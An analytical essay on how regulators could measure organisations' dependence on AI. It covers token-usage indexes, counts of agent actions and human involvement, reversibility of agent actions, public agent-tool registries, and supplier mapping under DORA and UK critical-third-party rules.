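The Generative AI Intensity Index, which New and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is the most developed plan for turning token counts into official statistics. It would measure how intensively companies use generative AI rather than whether they use it. A company where a few people occasionally open a chatbot and a law firm that runs thousands of contracts through a model would both answer "yes" to a survey on AI adoption, but their token counts would differ by orders of magnitude.

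The index would work in four steps:

1. Each provider takes the usage it already meters for billing.
2. It converts text, images, audio and video into a common unit called the Normalized Token Equivalent (NTE).
3. It attaches each business customer's code from the North American Industry Classification System, which US statistical agencies use to sort workplaces by their main activity.
4. It adds up the NTEs by industry, and where possible by region, and reports only the totals.

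In symbols, a customer's total is

NTE = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the amount of one kind of output, such as text tokens or seconds of video, and each w is the number of token equivalents assigned to one unit of it. Dividing by the number of workers gives an intensity that analysts can compare across industries. The results depend on the weights, which the proposal leaves to a pilot by the providers and to later standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is also unclear whether the index would count input. The proposal mostly describes counting outputs, which in the clerk's case would mean 23,000 tokens instead of 223,000.

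Brookings' *Counting AI* adopts the plan and combines it with surveys. The surveys would provide a representative benchmark, and provider telemetry would update it between surveys, much as the Atlanta Federal Reserve updates its running estimate of GDP as new data arrive. Brookings suggests using the index as an early warning for jobs, since a surge of AI use in legal services might come before a fall in demand for lawyers. The same warning could matter for dependence, because those lawyers are also the fallback if the AI fails.

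Dividing tokens by the number of workers can reveal a change that total volume misses, though the measure probably wasn't designed for this. If an insurer's claims department uses a steady 100 million tokens a month while its staff falls from 50 to 10, total volume stays the same, but tokens per worker rise from 2 million to 10 million. The ratio alone doesn't show whether use rose or staff fell, so a regulator would want both total tokens and the number of workers.

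The data should in principle be fairly easy to get, because agreements with a few companies would cover most of the market. New and colleagues cite 2025 estimates that Anthropic had 32% of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. Agreements with all four would have covered less than their combined 86%, because Meta's models were mostly open-weight at the time and many customers ran them through other companies or on their own machines.

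Monthly reporting would also be far quicker than financial authorities' own data collection, which is annual at best. But industry codes are too coarse to isolate critical functions. A hospital's emergency department and its fundraising office share one code, because the system classifies a workplace by the activity that produces most of its economic value. Privacy rules would also leave gaps, because statistical agencies normally withhold figures that could identify a single firm. If a region has only one grid operator, for example, the index may have no figure for a service that regulators especially need to monitor.

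### Resellers, tokenizers and private models

When a hospital's scheduling software calls another company's model, the model company's customer is the software vendor, so the index would record the hospital's use under software publishing. If the vendor buys through a cloud platform and both the platform and the model company report the traffic, the index might count it twice. New and colleagues recognise the problem and call for common rules on who reports what. Under the simplest rule, every reseller would attach the final customer's industry code to each request, and only the company that runs the model would count the tokens.

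OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, 20 times its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That is almost 20 trillion a day, close to the volume of OpenAI's entire API in the spring. Resale across borders also complicates the count. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are looking to sell through Amazon's cloud, and Huxiu asks which country's total should include those tokens.

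Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are easier to correct. If one provider's tokenizer turns a discharge letter into 1,300 tokens and another's turns it into 1,700, a hospital that switches from the first to the second appears to use 31% more AI while writing the same letters. Statisticians could run a fixed set of documents through every tokenizer and adjust for the difference, as they use a fixed basket of goods to compare prices. The set would have to include medical notes, legal forms and several languages, because the gap between tokenizers varies with the text. This adjustment would not correct for longer reasoning, because the extra tokens are real output. New and colleagues call that problem "token inflation" and say the index should allow for it, but don't give a method. They also warn that future models may change how they split text while processing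 it, which would leave statisticians without a stable unit.

Automatic switching between models makes all of these adjustments harder. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that 90% of queries to Microsoft's Copilot assistant now use a mode that picks a model for each task. Two identical requests may therefore use quite different numbers of tokens.

The index does not count the use of open-weight models that organisations run privately. A dispatch centre that moved its address matching from a provider's API to a server in its basement would drop to zero in the index, although it would need the AI as much as before. New and colleagues considered this use a significant minority in 2025 and suggest measuring it through voluntary reports or estimates based on computing power. It may well grow. Millward reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October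 2026 that business customers increasingly ask whether they can own the weights. An organisation could also switch to avoid attention, though running a capable model privately is expensive.

### What providers' usage studies reveal by sector

Some AI companies already study what people do with their models. New and colleagues describe two such efforts from 2025. OpenAI's economists classified more than 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from November 2022 to July 2025 by type of task. Anthropic's Economic Index covers conversations with its Claude models and business traffic through its API, and matches both to O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks.

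The task or occupation a chat relates to is a poor guide to the sector it comes from. A question about drug doses looks much the same whether a ward nurse, a nursing student or a worried parent asks it. The studies also have no data on what happens after the chat, such as whether a hospital acted on an answer. Anthropic's regional breakdown spans over 150 countries and every US state, but it covered only consumer use when New and colleagues reviewed it. Each company also uses its own categories, so nobody can simply add the results together.

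Their most useful feature for measuring dependence is that they try to separate people who use AI to help with a task from people who hand the whole task over. A shift towards handing work over in, say, insurance claims might show up before insurers cut their claims staff, but regulators could learn nothing from it about any particular insurer.

Companies' announcements to investors are even less specific about sectors. Microsoft said in October 2026 that the number of tasks Copilot automates had nearly doubled since July. Google says nearly 90% of the 100 largest US companies use its Gemini Enterprise product. Tunguz reports that Google also said in early 2026 that nearly 350 customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens. A list of those customers by sector would be more useful to a regulator than the total, and Google could presumably compile one quickly.

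For now, official surveys give a clearer split by industry. Brookings cites US Census Bureau figures, which measure only adoption, showing that about 18% of firms were using AI in December 2025, with rates of over 35% in the information sector and roughly 10–15% in manufacturing and retail.

### Spending, computing capacity and electricity

An advantage of measuring spending is that firms keep careful accounts of it, which auditors check. The records are also improving. Since 1 December 2026, Microsoft has by default billed small and midsize businesses by usage for some services under their Copilot licences, so their bills now show how much they use those services, which a flat fee did not.

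Much AI spending is hard to find in company accounts. Brookings notes that firms usually record the cost of building AI tools as ordinary running expenses, and that software companies often add AI to existing products without changing the price. A hospital's records system can therefore start using AI to draft every referral without any change in the hospital's bill.

Falling prices can make spending understate growth in AI use, the opposite problem to token inflation. Google said in early 2026 that it had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78%, so the same money could pay for about 4.5 times as much processing. At the Chinese company MiniMax, token volume in July 2026 was 20 times its January level, but annualised revenue rose only about fivefold between February and August. Spending and tokens can also rank companies in opposite orders. Huxiu puts OpenAI's annualised revenue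 at over $40 billion in July 2026 and that of ByteDance's model business at about $4 billion, although ByteDance reports eight times as many tokens as OpenAI's API. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions but its token figure excludes ChatGPT.

Spending on AI for critical functions may be too small to notice. At $2 per million tokens, the marketing office in the earlier example would spend $80,000 a month on its 40 billion tokens, while the ambulance dispatch centre would spend $400.

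A Federal Reserve (2026) note suggests tracking public indicators to see whether AI's effects spread from investment to jobs and productivity. This is reasonable for following a national economy, but investment mostly measures what companies expect to sell.

Computing capacity, the number and power of the chips available, has a similar weakness, because companies also use chips to train models and leave some idle. The amount of work a chip does also depends on how its owner runs it. With the same power supply, a provider can serve a few users very quickly or many users more slowly, and the second choice produces more tokens in total. Huxiu gives this as one reason China appears to process more tokens than the United States with much less computing capacity. Capacity data are most useful for assessing substitutes, since they help a regulator judge whether the remaining providers could absorb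 a failed provider's traffic. They might also reveal private use of open-weight models, because a bank that runs a large model itself has to buy or rent the chips.

Electricity is harder to misreport, because the utility has its own meter. But a data centre in one region may serve hospitals in ten others, and its meter doesn't separate their requests from video generation or training. Google has estimated that a typical Gemini text request uses 0.24 watt-hours. The Decoder objects that the estimate leaves out heavier uses, such as document analysis and agents' web searches, and probably reflects lightweight models. At Google's figure, the dispatch centre's 100,000 monthly AI-assisted calls would use 24 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a day. Even at a hundred times that figure, the calls would use less electricity than three such homes use in a month.

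## Counting what AI agents do

Counting an AI agent's actions comes closer to measuring dependence than counting tokens does, because an action changes something outside the model. A model that drafts a message to an ambulance crew may use as many tokens as an agent that sends one, but the draft has no effect until a dispatcher reads it and sends it. As long as software only writes text, a staff member still does the last step and needs to know roughly what a good result looks like. Once an agent does that step too, the organisation can move that person to other work, which is often why it bought the agent.

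Action counts still measure how heavily a service uses AI, not how much the service depends on it. But a regulator who knows which actions an agent takes also knows which tasks people would have to take back if it stopped. A regulator can't learn this from token counts.

### What a regulator could count

There are five obvious candidates:

- The number of tool calls is the simplest, because the model's provider can count them automatically.
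- The action share is the percentage of calls that change something, such as a database entry or a bank balance. The rest only look something up or process it.
- The irreversible share is the percentage of calls whose effects nobody can undo.
- Human involvement is the percentage of calls that a person directs, approves or at least supervises.
- Unattended length is how long an agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it.

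Percentages of calls can mislead, because agents make many lookups and a software update can change how many. Suppose a hospital's agent moves patients between beds and texts people when the hospital postpones their admission. If a new version of the software starts checking every ward list twice, bed moves and texts will make up a smaller percentage of the agent's calls, even if it makes as many of them as before.

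| Per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Bed moves, which staff can reverse | 190 | 190 |
| Texts to patients, which nobody can unsend | 10 | 10 |
| Action share | 10% | 5.3% |
| Irreversible share | 0.5% | 0.26% |

The agent does the same work after the update, but both shares have almost halved. A regulator would do better to ask for the number of changes and compare it with the number of patients.

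You can't tell from a product's name whether it is an agent, either. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, used at least one outside tool in one week of June 2026, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. A turn is one request and the work that follows it. They call tool use an imperfect proxy for agent work, since some tool calls only fetch a fact for a chat and some long agent jobs need few tools.

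### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applies most of these measures to real traffic. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, where thousands of customers run agents they have built. They couldn't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so they analysed each call on its own. To study complete sessions, they used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could see when the agent started and stopped and whether the user interrupted. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Anthropic's model Claude label the calls.

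Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the API calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible.

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because the sample counts calls, not jobs. Suppose one agent repairs a program with 200 file edits and test runs, while another settles a benefits claim with four calls, the last of which emails the decision to the claimant. Only one of the 204 calls (0.5%) is irreversible, but half the jobs ended with an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that long coding jobs are overrepresented for this reason. This probably also inflates software engineering's share and understates the share of fields whose tasks are short but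 important.

The 73% figure for human involvement is also uncertain. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. That seems right for what the call itself contains. But a customer may also have staff who review the agent's work afterwards, and Anthropic can't see them, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 73%.

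The sample contains a few traces of critical services. One group of calls retrieved patients' medical records, and another responded to fire emergencies. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave the fire group an average of 3.6 for risk and 5.2 for autonomy. But Anthropic can't distinguish real use from simulations and suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, so these scores don't show whether any fire service relies on Claude.

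The study also covers only one provider and only late 2025 and early 2026. Agents have spread quickly since then. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex had more than five times as many weekly users on 1 June 2026 as on 1 January.

### When an action can be undone

Whether an action is reversible depends on more than the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

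1. Someone must have a complete record of how things were before.
2. Whoever is responsible for the agent must already have the authority to put them back, without help from anyone else.
3. No outsider may have seen the change or acted on it.

An email to a patient fails the third condition even if the hospital deletes its own copy. Restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erases anything a colleague has added since.

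Waghmare and Sufi used a five-level scale to label 536 tools that agents can call. They put 62.1% in the read-only class and 21.5% in the irreversible class. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, which is a share of calls rather than tools, because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools. But the labels are unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original label, and 67 of the 73 mismatches put the tool in a less reversible class. If even careful labelling gives inconsistent results about half the time, a rise from 0.8% to 1.2% would be weak evidence of change for a regulator.

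For critical functions, the regulator should also ask how long it takes to reverse an agent's action. A benefits office can reclaim money that its agent sent to the wrong account, but the family that should have received it may go a week without food money. A correction is of little use if it takes longer than the longest interruption the function can tolerate.

The share of agent actions that are irreversible mainly measures the harm a faulty agent could do, and only indirectly measures dependence. It may be most useful here as a sign of trust. An organisation that lets an agent send payments or cancel appointments on its own has probably stopped treating it as a trial, and may soon stop keeping people ready to do the work.

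### What human involvement means

A nurse who types every instruction to an AI agent and a nurse who glances at its log once a shift both count as a human in the loop. Researchers have proposed finer scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts tasks into five steps, from those the AI handles alone to those where it can't function without constant human involvement. Either scale would be more useful to a regulator than asking whether a human is in the loop, because fallback capacity probably shrinks as the human's role does, from an operator who still does much of the job to an observer who may never have learned it.

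Approval rates alone are misleading. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in, and advises governments against requiring a human to approve every action. The company sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but its argument is reasonable for software, where a user can run the code and see if it works. The argument is weaker for medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

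A person who approves or interrupts an agent's actions may still be unable to do the job without it. Claude classified 87% of API calls for the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, which people would presumably find hardest to resume doing themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people still know how to do. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). If an insurer's claims office had the same split, its staff would still choose which claims to investigate but might have forgotten how to put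 a case together. A fall in their share of planning decisions would be more worrying, because the office would be losing people who understand the work at all. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, but those sessions matter most for this question.

Supervision also becomes less thorough as the number of agents grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few hospitals or banks are likely to be near that ratio yet. In those that reach it, a record that a person approved every action may not show that anyone reviewed those actions.

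Some firms have apparently become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% said that they let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said so. A drop of 19 points in one month is too fast to reflect much change in real systems, and the question combines firms that already allow this with those that only plan to. A regulator would need separate figures for the two groups.

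### How long agents work alone

Most unattended work is short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the decline occurred because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined tasks. If so, the measure depends partly on who is using the product.

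The length of a turn also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times faster than usual, so a 45-minute turn might take as little as 18 minutes with no less work done. Running agents side by side has a similar effect. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, and three agents working for 20 minutes do an hour of work in total.

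Counting the actions between one human instruction and the next avoids the problem of speed. In Claude Code, each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred. But the average was about five for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and 12 for experts. Longer chains of actions therefore tend to come from people who know the subject well and could perhaps manage better than most without the agent. A regulator who took long chains as a sign that users would struggle without the agent would often be wrong.

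Estimating how long the agent's work would take a person is more promising, because that is the labour an organisation would have to find if the agent stopped working. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample had delegated at least one task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours. A model made the estimates, and the sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn only from those who let OpenAI train on their requests. The same method could give a rough figure for a critical function. For example, agents might do all of a hospital's billing, which would take people 400 hours a week. If the agents stopped working and the hospital could free up only 100 hours of trained staff time a week, its fallback capacity would be about 25% and the backlog would grow by 300 hours a week.

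An easier way to look for autonomous agents is to check whether AI use continues when offices close. Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, did this in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026). He reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

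One reader commented that customers' requests arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that closed every ticket by itself would also be busiest then. This objection is sound, and it suggests a better test for services that never close, such as ambulance dispatch, where calls come in all weekend. If a dispatch centre's AI agents handle as many calls per hour on Sunday night, with a third of the staff on duty, as on Monday morning, the centre probably needs them on Sunday nights.

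### Public tools as an early signal

All these figures require data from an AI company or its customers. In a collaboration with the Bank of England, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, tried a method that does not need such data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026.

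The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which gives any compatible agent access to something like a calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a web browser. One server usually offers several tools. Many developers publish their servers on GitHub, where anyone can count them. Stein narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 genuine servers.

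A language model sorted the tools into three groups:

- Perception tools read data, for instance by searching for concert tickets.
- Reasoning tools analyse or plan, like a calculator.
- Action tools change something, by editing a file, sending money or steering a drone.

Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

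Stein estimated use by counting downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting figure as 24%. Among tools from registered companies, the action tools' share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

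The trend is probably real, but the 65% is estimated from downloads, so it does not measure the share of agents' actions that change something. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A tool that clicks buttons in a browser counts as an action tool even if the agent only uses it to read train timetables. In one of the two download registries, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular ones could change the result substantially. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

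The number of servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse. The paper's count, which runs one month longer, rose from 47 to 1,578. That is a 34-fold increase, while public tools of all kinds increased 36-fold over the same months, so payment servers seem to have kept pace with a general boom. However, Stein finds that high-stakes financial jobs have more action tools than the pattern across other occupations would predict.

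Public tools can give regulators useful early warning. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A financial regulator who saw payment tools multiplying in early 2025 could have started asking banks about them that spring.

Stein compares this method with three others. The table condenses his ratings.

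| | Public tools | Scraping websites, news and job adverts | Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | Usage data from AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicator | Yes | Yes | No, months or a year late | Partly, once use has begun |
| Wide coverage | Partly, mainly developers | Partly | Partly, critical firms only | Yes, if providers agree |
| Identifies user groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
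| Specific to a region | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly, public tools only | Partly, public announcements only | Yes, if answers are mandatory | Partly |
| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, needs private data |

He sensibly recommends starting with the two public sources for early scanning, then using surveys and usage data for a closer look. But his ratings for provider data seem generous, because the customer on record is often a software vendor. Only surveys get a clear "yes" for high-stakes uses, and they are also the slowest and most expensive of the four.

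### Private tools in critical services

Stein found 12,004 public servers mainly for information technology but only 186 for healthcare and 19 for energy and power systems. Some tools managed medication or filed taxes, but most of those in high-stakes occupations handled lower-stakes tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Hospitals and grid operators may still use agents in ways these counts miss. A hospital that connects an agent to its patient records will normally write the connection itself or buy it from a vendor, and neither the hospital nor the vendor has any reason to put it on GitHub.

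Anthropic's method would also miss much of this. The agent's calls might pass through Anthropic's API, but the company's system automatically drops any group of actions that too few customers perform. A task that only a few grid operators share may therefore never appear in the results, as with the proposed token index.

Public tools may also become less informative. If agents do more of their work through a browser, installed tools will reveal less about what they do, since the same browser can renew a parking permit or approve a disability claim. Agents may also write their own tools as they need them, and Stein expects his method to stop working if they do. He found signs of AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

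Counting actions in the system that receives them avoids most of these problems. For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' actions as a share of all transactions, and the same approach would work in other sectors. Suppose the hospital with the bed-management agent moves 200 patients a day. Its bed system records which account made each move, regardless of which model the agent runs on or how private its connection is. A year ago the agent made 60 of the daily moves. Now it makes 190, which raises its share from 30% to 95%. Staff make the other ten, all on the day shift, and the records show that nobody on the night shift has assigned a bed for months. The hospital could act on that well before an outage by having night staff assign beds by hand once a week.

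The count works only if agents have their own accounts. If the hospital's agent logs in with a nurse's password, the records will show its actions as the nurse's. Some researchers have proposed IDs for agents, which would help.

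## Mapping integrations and shared suppliers

The hospital's bed system can show that an agent makes 95% of the moves, but not whose model the agent runs on. If forty other hospitals use agents that run on the same model, a failure of that model could stop automatic bed assignment in all of them. No hospital could see this shared dependence from its own records, so somebody has to map the connections across many organisations.

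### Counting connections

An API integration is a working connection between an organisation's software and an AI model's API. An integration count is the number of these connections in an organisation, a sector or a country. A regulator could build one from four kinds of data:

- Model providers know which customers hold API keys, the codes that let software use a model. Their customer lists are accurate for direct buyers but leave out organisations that reach a model through a vendor's software.
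- IT departments keep inventories of the software they run, and some vendors supply a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a product. The list can easily omit a model that runs on another company's server. Newer formats such as CycloneDX have fields for outside services and AI models, but vendors have to fill them in.
- Anyone can search public code for programs that load a model provider's software library. Like counts of public agent tools, this is cheap and early but misses private code.
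- A hospital's network team can log which outside addresses its machines contact. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but usually not its destination. The logs catch connections that nobody declared, but not the calls that a vendor's own servers make.

Even an accurate count of integrations is a poor guide to dependence. Suppose a bank has 41 integrations, of which 40 belong to trials that staff could abandon tomorrow and one screens every outgoing payment. Ending the trials would cut the count by 98% without reducing the bank's dependence. The count also depends on how the bank arranges its network. If it routes all its AI traffic through one internal gateway to control costs, the provider may see a single connection instead of 41. A bank could also do this deliberately to look less reliant on AI.

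Another problem with sector-wide totals is that a few firms can dominate them. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems respondents listed (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Regulators can learn from a connection once they know which function it serves, how much of the work passes through it and what the organisation would do without it. Financial firms in the EU already have to record most of this.

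### What EU financial firms record

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a "register of information" on its contracts for digital services, which include AI models that it buys as a service. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm also has to record:

- how quickly it aims to restore the function after an interruption
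- how far the function relies on the service, on a scale that ends at "full reliance"
- how hard the provider would be to replace, and whether the firm has found an alternative
- whether it has an exit plan and could take the work back in-house
- the important subcontractors behind the service, each with a rank (1 for the direct provider, 2 for that provider's supplier, and so on)

This register comes closer than any other to what a monitor of AI dependence needs, because it links a supplier to a function, a recovery time and a judgement about substitutes. But the standard list of 19 service types that the European Commission adopted in 2024 has no category for AI, so a bank may enter a language model as "software as a service" or as data analysis. A supervisor can search the registers for OpenAI by name but can't list every AI service. Adding a field that identifies AI services would fix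 this at little cost.

Firms also decide for themselves which functions are important, and a bank can easily shorten its register by classing a function as unimportant, because it then doesn't have to list the subcontractors behind it. Supervisors need a common identification code for suppliers, because they can't count a supplier's customers if each bank spells the supplier's name differently. The EU securities regulator and the European Commission disagreed for months about which code to use, and WatersTechnology's *DORA stalls over identifier dispute* describes how this left firms unable to complete their registers.

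The registers reach EU supervisors once a year and show the position at the end of the previous year, so a contract from January may take over a year to appear. A less prominent duty requires firms to tell their national supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, and also when a function becomes critical. A supervisor who tagged the AI contracts among these notices would learn of some new dependencies before they began.

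### How supervisors choose critical providers

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, use the registers to choose the providers they will oversee directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical or important functions and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could respond before the final decision. DORA also requires the authorities to consider indirect reliance, so a company whose AI models reach banks only through software vendors could in principle qualify for direct oversight.

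In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the list covers cloud platforms, telecoms providers, consulting firms and market-data services, and includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. Supervisors can examine how these companies manage risk, report incidents and use subcontractors. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over the cloud providers could still be limited.

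In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, after consulting the regulators and the company, if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the company jointly. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that they can gather information, assess resilience and enforce special rules, but only for the systemic services that the company provides to finance. According to Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the company's duties include testing itself against severe scenarios, reporting incidents and assessing its own compliance. Banks remain fully responsible for their own suppliers.

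The first four UK designations of companies as critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to stay small.

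None of the UK's nine or the EU's 19 is a specialist AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is a partial exception because its group also develops the Gemini models, but whether UK oversight covers Gemini depends on which Google Cloud services count as systemic. MPs have called for the Treasury to designate AI providers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

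Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, because financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI in critical functions in 2025, and many buy models through cloud platforms that regulators already oversee. However, even a cloud platform that never goes down can't protect firms if the model company withdraws a model or changes its behavior.

Designation is also slow. HM Treasury (2024) recounts that a Bank of England committee began monitoring reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that the risk could grow without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations came three years later. A regulator who waited for an AI laboratory to appear on the list would probably get no warning. The data behind the list are more useful and should improve in the UK, where Linklaters expects firms to have to report more about their suppliers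 from 2027.

### Health, energy and government

Other sectors have lists that each cover part of the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. The list gives each device's manufacturer but not the hospitals that use the device. It also omits software that isn't a medical device, so it would not include the agent that assigns beds.

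Mandatory reliability standards for North American power grids require operators to identify their most important computer systems. The test is whether losing or misusing a piece of equipment would harm the grid within 15 minutes, regardless of any backup equipment. This is a useful measure of criticality because an operator can't dismiss a system as unimportant by pointing to a spare that may not work. But because the test leaves out backups, it doesn't measure dependence. The operators' lists are also confidential, and nobody appears to combine them into a map of shared AI suppliers.

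Governments publish more about their own use of AI. US federal agencies compile yearly inventories, and the 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies when first published. Agencies had to state, for example, whether a contractor had developed each system. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found complete information in only five of the 20 earlier inventories it reviewed. The UK has a public register of algorithmic tools in government, with fields for the supplier and the model. Central departments have to use it, but by January 2025 it held only 33 records.

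These inventories can help identify who supplies a particular office. If a benefits office records that a vendor's software drafts its decisions, a researcher can ask that vendor which model it uses. But each use is one entry regardless of its importance, so a tool that summarises meetings counts as much as one that checks benefit claims. The public will also be unable to see some of the most relevant EU data, because under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure will register their systems nationally instead of in the public EU database.

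### Tracing indirect suppliers

Only 24% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight adds that the total number of highly material systems also grew, so the number from third parties must have risen by more than half, although the two surveys didn't cover the same firms.

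Suppose a bank screens payments with software from one vendor, Alder, and keeps a second vendor, Birch, under contract as a backup. The bank could check whether Birch is a real backup like this:

1. List every product that payment screening needs, including the backup.
2. Ask each vendor which AI models its product calls, who hosts them and what the product does when they are unavailable.
3. Ask those companies the same questions, and continue until the answers reach the company that developed the model and the company that runs it.
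4. Match the names, since a brand, a parent company and an Irish subsidiary may be one supplier.
5. Look for any company that appears behind both products.

The bank might learn that Alder buys a model directly from its developer and that Birch buys the same model through a cloud platform. Birch would then protect the bank against an outage of the developer's API, because the cloud platform runs a separate copy. Birch would not help if the model had a fault or if the developer withdrew it everywhere. A useful map therefore records the model and its host separately.

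Public documents can confirm some of the vendors' answers. Under EU data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to share it with another company. Many software vendors therefore publish lists of their "subprocessors", which often include model companies, and they must tell customers about changes. A regulator watching the lists of twenty important vendors might see a new model company appear weeks before its model went into service. But the lists don't show which feature uses the model, and a grid-control product that handles no personal data may have no list.

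EU supervisors have reason to press further on subcontracting, which Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) lists among the next subjects for oversight of the 19 critical providers.

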